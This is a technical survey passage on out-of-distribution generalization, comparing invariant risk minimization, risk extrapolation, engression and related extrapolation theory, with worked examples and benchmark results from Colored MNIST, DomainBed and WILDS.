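Wang, He and Cui (2026) developed a theory of how models stop using features as the penalty grows, in *From Objectives to What Models Learn*. It uses the mathematics of phase transitions, such as a magnet losing its magnetism at a critical temperature. A model that has nearly stopped using a spurious feature gives it a small weight. When the weight is small, only the lowest-order terms of the training objective determine whether it reaches zero.

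In their simplest model, the weight on a feature is the product of two parameters. Let a be the strength of the feature's association with the label, γ the amount by which its behaviour varies between environments, and μ the strength of weight decay, a standard penalty on large parameters. With the feature scaled to variance 1, there are two basic cases:

- If the penalty has a quadratic term, the weight is a − √(μ(μ + λγ)), or zero once that expression is negative. The feature disappears completely at a finite λ.
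- If the penalty starts with a quartic (fourth-power) term, the weight is (a − μ)/(1 + λγ). It shrinks as λ grows but never reaches zero.

In a numerical example with μ = 0.1, a spurious feature has a = 0.5 and γ = 1, and a stable feature has a = 0.4 and γ = 0.1, so the spurious feature has the stronger association with the label.

| λ | Spurious weight, quadratic | Stable weight, quadratic | Spurious weight, quartic | Stable weight, quartic |
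|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| 15 | 0 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.12 |

The quadratic penalty removes the spurious feature at λ = 2.4 and the stable one at λ = 15. Values in between remove only the spurious feature, although they also reduce the weight on the stable one. If the stable feature varied as much between environments as the spurious one, the penalty would remove it first, and no λ would remove only the spurious feature.

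Methods that match the average features across environments behave like the quadratic case. IRM starts with a quartic term, but its higher-order terms can make the weight rise and fall as λ grows, with sudden drops at large values. This may be partly why IRM is hard to tune. The formulas are exact only for the simplest model, but experiments with small neural networks showed the same broad patterns.

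The penalties damaged stable features at lower strengths with 256 examples per environment than with 8,192, probably because chance differences between small samples make a stable feature look variable. Without further assumptions, a developer can't calculate the safe range of λ, because data from finitely many environments do not determine the true γ.

### When invariance is the right aim

The case for invariance is strongest when some inputs are effects of the label, or when a hidden factor influences both. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (Ahuja, Wang and colleagues, 2020) shows mathematically that ERM remains biased in these situations however much data it has. IRM comes close to the desired solution, at least for data generated by polynomial equations.

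Ahuja and colleagues found that under pure covariate shift, invariant risk minimization (IRM) and empirical risk minimization (ERM) converge to the same solution and need similar amounts of data. The relationship between input and label is already the same in every environment, so IRM has nothing to discard.

This is awkward for the cow example, which is a case of covariate shift if the input is the whole picture. ERM would learn to recognise cows on beaches from enough photos of them, so the main trouble is that such photos are rare. According to Lopez-Paz (2026), in *Against All Likelihood*, a network then learns the simple rule that fits most training examples and memorises the exceptions. IRMv1 doesn't obviously prevent this. A network that has memorised every training label has no error left in any environment, so rescaling its outputs can't reduce the error and the penalty vanishes.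 Arjovsky and colleagues suggest that invariance may still help when data are scarce, because spurious patterns are often simpler than the real ones. This is plausible, but their theorem does not prove it.

It helps to know where the labels come from. Arjovsky and colleagues argue that when people label images by looking at them, the image determines the label, and the relation between image and label tends to be the same everywhere, so ERM has a good chance of success. But if the input is an X-ray and the label is a biopsy result, both depend on the tumour, and the relation between them may change from one hospital to another.

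Lopez-Paz, who co-wrote the original IRM paper, makes the much broader argument that we should judge whether a statement is true by its invariance across relevant changes of environment, not by its probability under a single distribution. But someone still has to decide which changes are relevant. If a hospital revises its criteria for a diagnosis, the label's relation to every input may change, and then there may be no invariant predictor to find.

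A relation that holds in every training environment may not hold in others. Kamath and colleagues studied families of environments controlled by a numerical setting, such as the proportion of cows on grass. If the probabilities are analytic functions of the setting, their values on any small interval determine them everywhere, and almost any two environments are enough to identify the invariant predictors, provided the inputs and labels take finitely many values. If the probabilities are only continuous, even infinitely many environments from one part of the range may not be enough, because the relation can change outside it. It is impossible to tell which case applies using only data from that part of the range.

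An invariant relation also doesn't guarantee a constant risk. In the linear example, the X₁ rule is correct in every environment, but its risk is s, so an operator who has seen risks of 1 and 4 could later face a risk of 25. Kamath and colleagues also describe two invariant rules, one with a loss of 0.47 everywhere and the other with a loss of 0.47 + 0.09θ, where θ depends on the environment. If θ is negative in all the training environments, IRM selects the second rule, although its loss is higher wherever θ is positive. Avoiding that choice requires information about how risks change across environments, which risk extrapolation uses.

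## Training to extrapolate beyond the observed conditions

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) checks whether one classifier is the best choice in every environment, without comparing the sizes of the risks. Risk extrapolation (REx), which Krueger and colleagues proposed in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, compares these sizes and uses no other information about the environments.

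### Risk extrapolation

Projecting the earlier cow detector's risks (0.05 with 90% of cows on pasture, 0.10 with 80%) to a country with 10% meant giving them weights of −7 and 8. ERM uses only positive weights. So does group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which minimises the highest training risk. The minimax form of REx, MM-REx, allows negative ones:

minimise over f the largest value of Σₑ λₑRₑ(f), where the weights λₑ add up to 1 and none is below λ_min.

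MM-REx with λ_min = 0 is group DRO. With a negative λ_min, the weighted risk is largest when every environment gets weight λ_min except the one with the highest risk, which gets the remaining weight. At λ_min = −7, the cow detector's extrapolated risk is again 0.45. A second detector with a risk of 0.12 in both environments performs worse than the cow detector in each, but its extrapolated risk is 8 × 0.12 − 7 × 0.12 = 0.12, so MM-REx selects it.

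Negative weights can also describe impossible environments. A weight of 3 on the 90% environment and −2 on the 80% one gives an environment where 110% of cows stand on pasture. MM-REx then gives up some accuracy to protect against an environment that cannot occur.

Krueger and colleagues found a second version, V-REx, simpler and more stable to train:

minimise Σₑ Rₑ(f) + β · (variance of the training risks) over f.

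Setting β = 0 gives ERM, and a very large β forces the risks to be equal. With two environments, MM-REx penalizes the absolute difference between the risks, and V-REx penalizes the squared difference.

Equalising risks across training environments favours invariant predictors because a spurious feature usually helps more in some environments than in others. In Colored MNIST, a classifier that uses only colour has error rates of 20% and 10% in the two training environments, and one that uses only shape has 25% in both. If the risk is the error rate, the V-REx objective is 0.30 + 0.0025β for the colour classifier and 0.50 for the shape classifier, so the shape classifier has the lower objective when β exceeds 80.

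REx can also help when there is no spurious feature to remove. Suppose a triage model is too simple to tell urgent patients from routine ones, and can only choose what share of them to flag. Missing an urgent patient adds 4 to the loss and a false alarm adds 1. In the two training hospitals, 5% and 15% of patients are urgent. ERM and group DRO both flag nobody, which gives risks of 0.2 and 0.6 in the two hospitals but would give a risk of 3.6 in a hospital where 90% of patients are urgent. REx with a strong penalty flags 80% of patients at random, which gives a risk of 0.8 in every hospital. The example follows one by Krueger and colleagues, who use it to argue that REx protects a limited model against covariate shift, which IRM does not try to do. If the model is only used in hospitals like the two in training, however, REx has a higher risk than flagging nobody.

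The timing of the penalty also matters. In experiments on Colored MNIST, a strong penalty from the start pushed the network towards a constant output before it had learned anything useful. When the penalty came too late, the network had already begun to memorise its training examples. Memorisation removes the differences that REx relies on, and it also removes the IRMv1 penalty. Krueger and colleagues suggest raising the penalty when overfitting begins, which a developer can detect without test data, but they derived this rule from a single dataset.

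### When equal risks identify the causes

In a linear model, equal risks can be enough to find the true coefficients of the label's direct causes. Krueger and colleagues prove this for environments that each fix one input at a chosen value. Each input needs three such values, so 20 inputs require 60 environments.

Suppose a rule has the wrong coefficient on some input, and an environment fixes that input at x. The rule's risk, measured as mean squared error, is then a quadratic function of x, and a quadratic takes any given value at most twice. So if the risk is the same at three different values of x, the coefficient must be right.

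Invariant causal prediction compares the distribution of the residuals across environments, whereas this result requires comparing only their mean square. But the result holds only if the inputs include all direct causes of the label, the mechanism that generates the label is the same in every environment, and the label is equally noisy for every input.

### When the correct predictor has unequal risks

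The earlier linear example, in which X₁ and the noise in Y have variance s and the noise in X₂ has variance 1, breaks the last of these conditions. V-REx treats the unequal risks of the correct rule, X₁, as a fault:

| Rule | Risk at s = 1 | Risk at s = 4 | V-REx objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 1.00 | 4.00 | 5.00 + 2.25β |
| 0.29·X₁ + 0.71·X₂ (ERM) | 0.59 | 0.84 | 1.43 + 0.015β |
| X₂ | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

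For a rule a·X₁ + b·X₂, the risk is s·[(1 − a − b)² + (1 − b)²] + b². This risk is the same for every s only if the term in square brackets is zero, which requires b = 1 and a = 0. So Ŷ = X₂ is the only linear rule with equal risks. A stronger penalty moves the model towards this rule, raising the weight on X₂ from 0.71 under ERM to 0.78 at β = 10 and 0.87 at β = 100. If the sign of the relation between X₂ and Y later reverses, the risks of the X₂ rule become 9 and 33, while those of the X₁ rule are still 1 and 4.

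The opposite happens if the noise in Y stays fixed and the noise in X₂ varies. Equal risks then require b = 0, and V-REx finds X₁. A developer therefore has to know whether some environments are intrinsically harder than others. Hospitals probably differ in this way, since a specialist centre receives the patients whom other doctors could not diagnose. Krueger and colleagues tried to correct for unequal difficulty by subtracting the label variance from each risk, but this did not work and spoiled the results in cases that REx had handled well.

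### Why inputs outside the old range need a different method

REx covers only reweighted combinations of the training environments. If no environment contains a 38 °C day, such days have probability zero in every combination, even with weights such as 8 and −7. For a support-extending shift, the developer has to extrapolate the function itself.

Data from more environments does not help a model extrapolate if none of them extends the observed range. Suppose electricity demand depends on temperature in exactly the same way in 50 cities, none of which has had a day above 30 °C. The relation is invariant across the cities, but the data fit both a curve where demand climbs steeply above 30 °C as people buy air conditioners and one where it levels off because every air conditioner is already running.

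Christiansen and colleagues assume that the label is an unknown function of the inputs plus noise, and that a hidden factor may influence both the inputs and the label. They prove that if the function can be any continuous one and the shift moves inputs outside the support of the training data, then for any predictor and any number c, however large, some data-generating process produces exactly the same training data but gives the predictor a worst-case squared error at least c above the best achievable. This is true even when the training data determine the function perfectly within their support.

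One remedy is to restrict the function to a class in which any two members that agree on the old range agree everywhere. Straight lines form such a class, as do polynomials up to a fixed degree and smooth curves that continue as straight lines past the edge of the data. Limiting the slope gives a weaker, approximate guarantee near the old range. As with the sine curve, the training data are not enough to confirm that the chosen class is right.

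### What ordinary models do outside their range

Even when a developer makes no explicit assumption about extrapolation, the type of model implies one. Shen and Meinshausen (2023), in *Engression*, compared several types on a cubic curve, using training inputs between −2 and 2. Outside that range, linear regression continued in a straight line, a forest of decision trees predicted a constant, and a neural network that had fitted the training data almost perfectly behaved arbitrarily.

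A single hidden unit illustrates part of the reason. A common type outputs max(0, wx + b), which is zero on one side of a kink and a sloping line on the other. If the kink lies beyond the data, the unit may output zero on every training example, in which case the training data don't constrain its slope. For example, adding 10 · max(0, x − 3) to a network trained on inputs up to 2 changes none of its training predictions but adds 10 to its prediction at x = 4. A network with a single input and a finite number of such units is a straight line beyond the last kink, but the slope of that line may have little to do with the true function.

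Dong and Ma (2023), whose work Shen and Meinshausen describe, found two-layer networks that agree perfectly on one distribution but differ greatly on a wider one. They also studied functions that add up a separate curve for each input, assuming that the distribution of each input on its own changes little. For example, a demand model might be trained on data that includes hot days and public holidays but no hot public holidays. Predicting demand on a hot public holiday is a milder kind of extrapolation than predicting it at a temperature nobody has recorded.

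In practice, this arbitrariness leads networks to disagree. Shen and Meinshausen trained networks to predict one air pollutant from another, using only the lowest quarter of the input's values. The networks had three to nine layers, and each depth was trained ten times from different random starting points. Their predictions agreed closely inside the training range but varied widely outside it, especially for deeper networks.

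### Engression

A monotone curve always rises or always falls, but its values inside the observed range do not determine its values outside it. Shen and Meinshausen's method, engression, can still extrapolate such curves by changing the assumption about where the noise enters. It assumes Y = g(X + η), which adds the noise η to the input before applying the function g, instead of the usual Y = g(X) + η, which adds it afterward.

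The records of a city's electricity supplier might contain noise of the second kind. If the airport thermometer reads 30 °C when the city is at 32 °C, that day's demand is the demand at 32 °C. The records therefore contain information about temperatures that the thermometer has never shown.

Extracting this information requires the whole distribution of labels at each input, because the average alone mixes together the demand at many different true temperatures. Engression trains a network that receives the input together with a random number and outputs one possible label. Let G and G′ be two outputs for the same input with different random numbers. The network minimises the energy loss, which is the average of

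|Y − G| − ½ · |G − G′|.

The first term rewards outputs close to the real label, and the second rewards variety. Suppose the label for some input is −1 or +1 with equal probability. A network that always outputs 0 has a loss of 1, while one that outputs −1 and +1 equally often has a loss of 1 − ½ = 0.5. In general, the loss is lowest when the outputs have the same distribution as the labels.

For a full example, let g(z) = z², let the inputs run from 1 to 2, and let the noise be uniform between −1 and 1. The labels then have these percentiles:

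| Percentile | Noise | Label at X = 1.5 | Label at X = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50th | 0 | 2.25 | 4.00 |
| 75th | 0.5 | 4.00 | 6.25 |
| 90th | 0.8 | 5.29 | 7.84 |
| 100th | 1 | 6.25 | 9.00 |

An analyst who sees only the labels can recover g in three steps:

1. The noise has a median of 0, so the median label at each input is g at that input. This gives g between 1 and 2.
2. The 75th percentile at X = 1.5 is 4, which is also the median at X = 2. The 75th percentile of the noise must therefore be 2 − 1.5 = 0.5.
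3. The 75th percentile at X = 2 is then g(2 + 0.5), so g(2.5) = 6.25. Repeating this for the other percentiles gives the curve up to g(3) = 9.

Step 2 is valid because g is monotonic. It rises throughout, so the day with the 75th-percentile noise also has the 75th-percentile label. If g rose and then fell, sorting the labels would no longer sort the noise.

Shen and Meinshausen prove that, with unlimited data and a correct model, engression recovers g up to the largest input plus the largest noise. More noise therefore allows further extrapolation. How far the developer can extrapolate also depends on the quantity being predicted. In the example, engression determines the median label for inputs up to 3, but the 90th percentile only for inputs up to 2.2, because that percentile depends on g at the input plus 0.8. The mean at any input above 2 depends partly on g at points beyond 3, where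 g remains unknown.

Real datasets also contain few examples near the limit. If the inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, about 250 of 1,000 examples carry information about g beyond 2, but only about 10 carry information about g beyond 2.8. For quadratic curves, Shen and Meinshausen prove a bound on the error in the coefficients that shrinks with the cube root of the number of examples, so halving the bound takes eight times as much data.

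### When the noise enters after the function

If Y = g(X) + η, the labels at X = 2 lie between 3 and 5 in the same example. Their spread comes entirely from the noise, and g could continue in any way beyond 2 as long as it keeps increasing. Shen and Meinshausen prove that knowing the full distribution of labels then does not help with extrapolation, unless g belongs to a class of functions whose values on the old range determine them everywhere. This agrees with the impossibility result of Christiansen and colleagues, whose model also adds the noise after applying the function.

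A developer may apply engression to such data by mistake. When noise is added before the curve is applied, steep parts of the curve stretch the noise and flat parts compress it, so labels with the same spread at every input look like evidence of a constant slope. Shen and Meinshausen show that, in a quadratic case with training data at only two input values, engression then tends towards the straight line through the two medians. For the curve x + x² observed at 1 and 2, this line is 4x − 2, which gives 10 instead of 12 at x = 3. Ordinary regression could be further off, because infinitely many parabolas pass through two points.

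The spread of the labels partly tests the noise-first model. If the spread does not grow where the curve is steep, the model is probably wrong. If it does grow there, that is weaker evidence for the model, because labels can be noisier at high inputs for other reasons. The model's crucial assumption is that a unit of noise has the same effect as a unit of input. A supplier can defend this assumption when the noise comes from an inaccurate thermometer, but not when it comes from a factory that switches its machines on at random.

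On real data, engression did well even where this assumption was doubtful. Shen and Meinshausen set up 590 tasks from 30 pairs of variables in fields such as climate science and public health. In each task they trained on the lower or upper part of one variable's range and tested on the rest. For nearly every pair, they predicted each variable from the other, and the noise-first model can't be fully correct in both directions unless the relation is linear. Averaged over settings, engression's squared error was more than double the best method's in 2% of tasks, against 21% for ordinary networks trained on squared error and 11% for linear regression. The good result for linear regression suggests that many of these relations were close to straight outside the training range, so engression's tendency to extrapolate in a straight line may explain some of its success.

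### Very smooth functions

A different assumption is that the function is extremely smooth. If it is analytic, it can in principle be continued from any small interval, but small errors can ruin the continuation in practice. For example, one polynomial of degree 10 stays between −1 and 1 for all inputs between −1 and 1, but exceeds 7,500 at 1.5. If those inputs are the training range, an error of this shape that is at most one thousandth within the range grows to more than 7 at 1.5.

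Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang (2026), in *Into the Danger Zone*, prove that stable extrapolation is still possible for certain functions of very many inputs. The functions are holomorphic, which means that they extend smoothly to complex numbers, and each further input on the list must matter less than the ones before it. In training, every input lies between −1 and 1. In use, it may lie anywhere between −ω and ω. Apart from logarithmic factors and the effect of noise, the largest error over the wider range falls with the number of examples m as

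m^(1 − 1/p), provided that (ζ^(2/p − 1) − 1) · B < ε, where ζ = ω + √(ω² − 1).

Here p is a number between 0 and 1, and a smaller p means faster convergence. ε is a budget that describes how far the function stays smooth, and B is the sum of what the individual inputs charge to that budget. (These charges also have to shrink quickly enough along the list.) Take p = ½, for which the error falls in proportion to 1/m:

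| Range in use | Largest permitted B |
|---|---|
| −1.1 to 1.1 | 0.36ε |
| −1.5 to 1.5 | 0.06ε |
| −2 to 2 | 0.02ε |

Doubling the range thus requires a function about 18 times less sensitive than widening it by a tenth. A developer can also raise the limit by accepting slower convergence. At p = ⅔ the error falls only as 1/√m, but the limit for the range from −1.5 to 1.5 rises from 0.06ε to 0.17ε.

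Within these limits, the guarantee holds for every distribution on the wider range, including one entirely outside the training data. The usual bounds, by contrast, include a term for the distance between the training and test distributions, which does not shrink with more data. The theorem covers only particular families of polynomials and networks, so it doesn't imply that networks in general will extrapolate. But when Adcock and colleagues trained a standard fully connected network on a formula for the weight of an aircraft wing, its error outside the training range also kept falling as they added data, though more slowly than the error inside.

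This kind of smoothness is a reasonable assumption for many physical simulations, because the solutions of many differential equations provably depend on their parameters in this way. Nobody has a comparable proof for the relation between a patient's record and a diagnosis.

### Combining invariance with extrapolation

Some shifts change a spurious relation and also move inputs outside the training range. Christiansen and colleagues designed the NILE method for one such case. Suppose a model predicts crop yield from the amount of fertiliser, and farmers use more fertiliser on poor soil, but the data do not record soil quality. Ordinary regression then underestimates the effect of fertiliser. Suppose also that subsidies differ between regions and affect yields only by changing how much fertiliser farmers use. Economists call such a variable an instrument.

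If the model has found the true effect of fertiliser, its errors should have the same average at every level of subsidy. This is an invariance condition, with the subsidy in the role of the environment. NILE fits a flexible curve by minimising the sum of three terms:

- the squared prediction error
- λ times the squared size of the part of the errors that the subsidy predicts
- γ times the curvature of the curve.

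It uses the smallest λ at which a statistical test no longer detects a relation between the errors and the subsidy. Outside the range of fertiliser amounts in the data, it extends the curve as a straight line with its slope at the nearest end of that range.

In simulations with 200 examples per dataset, NILE was slightly worse inside the observed range than an existing method that also uses an instrument, but better for large shifts outside it. The true curves in these simulations continued as straight lines outside that range, so the results do not test NILE's assumption of linear extrapolation.

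Christiansen and colleagues prove that if the subsidy moves outside its old range, and its effect on fertiliser use may be any continuous function, then every rule except the true effect of fertiliser on yield can be wrong by an arbitrarily large amount. This holds even when the developer knows that yield is a linear function of fertiliser, as long as soil quality influences both.

More recently, *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (Yoshida and Slavakis, 2025) applies the negative weights of REx to the IRMv1 penalty. To motivate this, Yoshida and Slavakis prove that when the total training risk is at most δ, the IRMv1 penalty in each environment is at most 2Lδ, where L measures how quickly the slope changes as the outputs are rescaled. A model with a low enough training risk therefore has a small penalty whichever features it uses. This is especially dangerous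 when the training environments are so similar that a spurious feature works well in all of them.

As a remedy, Yoshida and Slavakis extrapolate the IRMv1 penalty to more extreme environments. REx can extrapolate risks because a risk is a plain average over examples, but the IRMv1 penalty is the square of an average slope. They therefore square each example's slope before averaging, then combine the results from different environments in either of the two ways that REx combines risks.

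They tested the method on a linear problem with five true causes and five spurious inputs, measuring the average squared error in the weights on the true causes. When the training environments were moderately similar, the minimax version reduced this error from 0.80 to 0.22. When they were very similar, it reduced the error only from 1.42 to 1.01, which is about the same as the error of 1.00 from a rule that ignores the causes, since the true weights are all 1.

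On four image datasets, adding the variance version to IRMv1 raised average accuracy from 68.2% to 69.3%. Most of the gain came from Colored MNIST, where accuracy rose from 64.7% to 68.1%. On PACS, which consists of photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches, the combined method scored 75.9%, slightly below the 76.7% from ordinary training.

Squaring before averaging can also penalize the correct rule more than a spurious one. In the linear example with s, the original penalty is zero for the correct rule, X₁, because positive and negative slopes cancel. The new penalty for X₁ is 4s², or 4 and 64 in the two training environments. For the spurious rule, X₂, it is 20 and 44. X₂ has the lower total penalty, the smaller difference between environments and the lower training risk, so both versions of the hybrid select it over X₁ at any setting. Yoshida and Slavakis kept the label noise constant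 across environments in their linear experiments, so those experiments did not reveal this problem.

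## How the two approaches have compared in experiments

Researchers have compared IRM and REx most directly on Colored MNIST, where a digit's colour predicts its label in training and misleads in the test environment. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* keeps the original IRM network and settings and replaces only the penalty, with these accuracies in percent:

| Method | Training environments | Reversed test environment |
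|---|---|---|
| V-REx | 71.5 | 68.7 |
| IRM | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| MM-REx | 72.4 | 66.1 |
| Group DRO | 88.9 | 22.3 |
| ERM | 87.4 | 17.1 |
| Network that sees no colour | 73.5 | 73.0 |

V-REx leads IRM by 1.8 points, less than the uncertainty in IRM's score. *Fishr* (2021), which introduces another method of this kind, repeats the experiment with ten runs per method and reports 67.2% for V-REx, 65.6% for IRM and 14.0% for ERM. The two penalties therefore perform about equally well here, and both score about 50 points higher than ordinary training (ERM).

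In the same rerun, ERM scored 71.0% on test digits without colour, compared with 68.6% for V-REx and 66.1% for IRM. ERM had learned the shapes at least as well as the other two, so the penalties mainly changed which cue the network relied on when shape and colour disagreed.

All these scores depend on settings tuned on the test environment, so Krueger and colleagues print their own scores struck through.

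### Why the same methods score 52% in DomainBed

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a common test bed that gives every method the same network, the same data processing and 20 random settings. On Colored MNIST, ERM scored 52.0% and IRM 51.8%, and Krueger and colleagues later obtained 52.1% for V-REx. Guessing between the two classes would score about 50%, so all three methods appear to have been guessing.

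They were not. Each figure is an average over three experiments that hold out different environments, and the separate scores look nothing like 52%. The table gives them for two ways of choosing among the trained models:

| Held-out environment | ERM, chosen on training environments | IRM, chosen on training environments | ERM, chosen on test environment | IRM, chosen on test environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
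| Colour agrees with label in 90% of cases | 72.7 | 72.0 | 72.3 | 72.7 |
| Colour agrees in 80% | 73.2 | 73.2 | 73.1 | 72.8 |
| Colour agrees in 10% | 10.0 | 10.1 | 30.0 | 65.2 |
| Average | 52.0 | 51.8 | 58.5 | 70.2 |

Holding out the 90% or the 80% environment makes the task easy, because the reversed environment is then part of the training data. With the 90% environment held out, the training agreement rates of 80% and 10% average 45%, so colour barely predicts the label in the pooled data. ERM learns the shapes and comes close to the 75% ceiling.

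Only the 10% row corresponds to the original experiment. In that row, models chosen on the training environments score exactly the same as a classifier that looks only at colour. *Causal Balancing for Domain Generalization* (2022) reports nearly the same figures from a separate run, 10.0% for ERM and 10.2% for IRM. V-REx's average of 52.1% implies much the same pattern, because a score of about 73% in each of the two easy cases would mean about 10% in the hard one.

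### Choosing a model without test data

The rule for choosing among the 20 settings moves IRM from 10.1% to 65.2% in the reversed environment. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared three rules:

- Training-domain validation sets aside some data from every training environment, pools it, and picks the model with the highest accuracy on the pool.
- Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation trains with one training environment missing, measures accuracy on the missing one, and repeats this for each environment. The setting with the best average is then used to train on all of them.
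- Test-domain validation picks the model with the highest accuracy on data from the test environment.

Training-domain validation can undo the effect of the IRM penalty. On the pooled data from the 80% and 90% environments, a classifier that follows colour is right 85% of the time, and one that follows shape is right at most 75% of the time. If any of the 20 settings has a penalty too weak to suppress colour, training-domain validation will select it. IRM's 65.2% shows that good settings were available, but this selection rule did not choose them.

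Choosing settings by testing on a left-out environment did not help. With only the 80% and 90% environments available, colour predicts the label well in whichever one is left out, and both methods again scored 10%. In the two easy cases, accuracy fell to between 46% and 50%. There the rule trains a network on one environment and tests it on another where colour has the opposite meaning. A network that has learned colour does worse than chance on that test, so the rule probably favours settings under which the network learns almost nothing.

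Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a training method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings, and they reject validation on the test domain for benchmarking. An operator preparing for unforeseen shifts has no test-domain data, so the 10% figure is more relevant.

The two experiments also differ in batch size. *How Does Distribution Matching Help Domain Generalization* (2024) points out that the original IRM code computes its penalty on batches of 25,000 images, while DomainBed uses fewer than 512, which makes invariance harder to learn. But IRM's 65.2% with test-domain validation is close to the original 66.9%, so the selection rule probably accounts for most of the drop.

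Some methods do better under the strict rule. The balancing method in *Causal Balancing for Domain Generalization* raised ERM's accuracy from 10.0% to 37.6% in the reversed environment, which is still worse than random guessing. Better data can help more. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) adds a fourth environment to Colored MNIST. If colour agrees with the label in 70% of that environment's cases, the worst score stays far below the median, but if colour agrees in only 20%, the worst score moves much closer to the median, because the other environments now include a second one with reversed colours.

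Researchers can also tune a method on a different task. Krueger and colleagues chose settings on VLCS, which combines four existing photo collections, and used the same settings on PACS, which contains photos and artwork. The three methods performed about equally, with REx scoring 71.1%, IRM 70.9% and ERM 70.6%.

The choice of method mattered more when agents were trained to control simulated bodies. The agents' observations included a copy of part of the body's state, multiplied by 1 in one training environment, by 2 in the other and by 3 in the test. After tuning on a third task, REx did better than both IRM and ERM on the two reported tasks. The test continues the difference between the training environments in the same direction, as REx assumes.

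### Added covariate shift and unequal noise

Krueger and colleagues expected REx to beat IRM when the distribution of inputs also changes between environments, and built three variants of Colored MNIST to test this. In one, the training environments have different class balances. In another, they have different digits representing each class, and in the third, they have different shades of red and green. V-REx beat IRM on all three.

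IRM might simply have had bad settings, so they also tried 340 random settings at each level of imbalance. At some strong levels, none of IRM's settings did better than guessing, while 4.4%, 23.7% and 2.0% of REx's did in the three variants. (When the imbalance was mild, more of IRM's settings passed their check than REx's.)

REx's advantage is real but may be hard to use. If 2.0% of settings work, a developer who tries 20 at random has about a one-in-three chance of trying at least one that works, and must then identify it without test data.

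IRM wins when the labels are noisier in some environments than in others. The linear example with s predicts this, and Krueger and colleagues confirmed it on linear tasks from the original IRM paper. They measured the squared error in the weights that each method gives to the label's causes and to its effects. The correct weight on an effect is zero. In the simplest version of the task, the results were:

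| What varies between environments | Causes, IRM | Causes, REx | Effects, IRM | Effects, REx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise in the effects | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.008 |
| Noise in the label | 0.005 | 0.039 | 0.10 | 19.2 |

Both methods find nearly the right weights when only the noise in the effects varies, but REx puts large weights on inputs it should ignore when the noise in the label varies.

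### DomainBed and WILDS

DomainBed has six more image datasets, including PACS, VLCS and Beery and colleagues' camera-trap pictures. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained 45,900 networks, using nine methods and all three selection rules. Under each rule, no method's average beat ERM's by more than about a point. The table shows their results for ERM and IRM with training-domain validation. The V-REx scores come from *ADRMX* (2023), which uses the same rule.

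| Dataset | ERM | IRM | V-REx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 52.0 | 51.8 | 51.8 |
| Rotated MNIST | 98.0 | 97.9 | 97.9 |
| VLCS | 77.4 | 78.1 | 78.3 |
| PACS | 85.7 | 84.4 | 84.9 |
| Office-Home | 67.5 | 66.6 | 66.4 |
| Terra Incognita (camera traps) | 47.2 | 47.9 | 46.4 |
| DomainNet | 41.2 | 35.7 | 33.6 |
| Average | 67.0 | 66.0 | 65.6 |

Most of the difference in the averages comes from DomainNet, which has 345 classes. Without it, they would be 71.3%, 71.1% and 71.0%.

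With test-domain validation, the nine methods in the original run averaged between 68.2% and 69.4%. These differences are smaller than the variation from repeating the study. IRM averaged 69.2% in the original run and 66.9% in the table in *Fishr*, a gap of 2.3 points.

These comparisons depend heavily on the quality of the ERM baseline. ERM scored 70.6% on PACS in the experiment by Krueger and colleagues, which used an older network, and 85.7% in Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's DomainBed. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspect that their ERM did well because they used a bigger network, strong data augmentation (random crops, flips and colour changes) and careful tuning, and say that rival methods might benefit from the same changes.

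Later methods have done somewhat better. *Fishr* trains a model so that its gradients vary by the same amount within every training environment. With test-domain validation, it averaged 70.8%, against 68.7% for ERM. It beat ERM on all five datasets of real images, though by less than a point on four of them.

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) collects shifts that arise in practice. The collection includes medical images, satellite images and text, according to *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026). One of its tasks is to find tumours in tissue slides from hospitals that supplied no training data. Salaudeen and colleagues count WILDS and DomainBed among the studies suggesting that no proposed method consistently beats ERM.

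These ties may be partly because most of the datasets contain little of the shift that IRM and REx target. *OoD-Bench* (2021) separates diversity shift, where the test data look different from anything in training, from correlation shift, where a spurious feature changes its relation to the label. Most datasets it examines show mainly one or the other, and most methods don't perform equally well on both. According to *The Two Dimensions of Worst-case Training and the Integrated Effect* (2022), only a couple of methods beat ERM on each kind.

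In DomainBed, only Colored MNIST clearly has correlation shift. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that in the other six datasets the environment changes the images but probably not the relation between image and label. This is close to pure covariate shift, where Ahuja and colleagues showed that IRM and ERM converge to the same solution. The theory therefore predicts a tie on those datasets, and a tie there is little evidence of how IRM would perform if a spurious feature's correlation with the label reversed.

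### Recent benchmarks

ERM has continued to outperform IRM. In *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), ERM leads IRM by 2.7 points on PACS, 8.4 on Office-Home and 8.5 on the camera-trap images.

In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained 7,402 networks on data that combine several signals, such as video and sound. They compared ERM with eight methods designed for such data and chose every model by training-domain validation. The eight did not include IRM or REx, so the study addresses only the general question of whether special training methods help. The last column gives the accuracy of a network trained directly on the target environment.

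| Task | ERM | Best of the eight | Trained on target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions in kitchens (video and sound) | 59.8 | 64.9 | 71.1 |
| Actions by people, animals and cartoon figures (video and sound) | 68.9 | 71.0 | 92.8 |
| Faults in electric motors (vibration and sound) | 69.9 | 78.2 | 99.9 |
| Sentiment (video, sound and text) | 65.6 | 66.6 | 75.2 |

Dong and colleagues call the gains over ERM marginal, which is fair for sentiment, but the 8.3-point gain on motor faults is substantial. But nobody could have known in advance which method would achieve it. The best method for kitchens came last on motors, at 69.1%, below ERM. Rankings also changed when the researchers corrupted the inputs with noise or blur, and the method ranked second on clean data fell to seventh.

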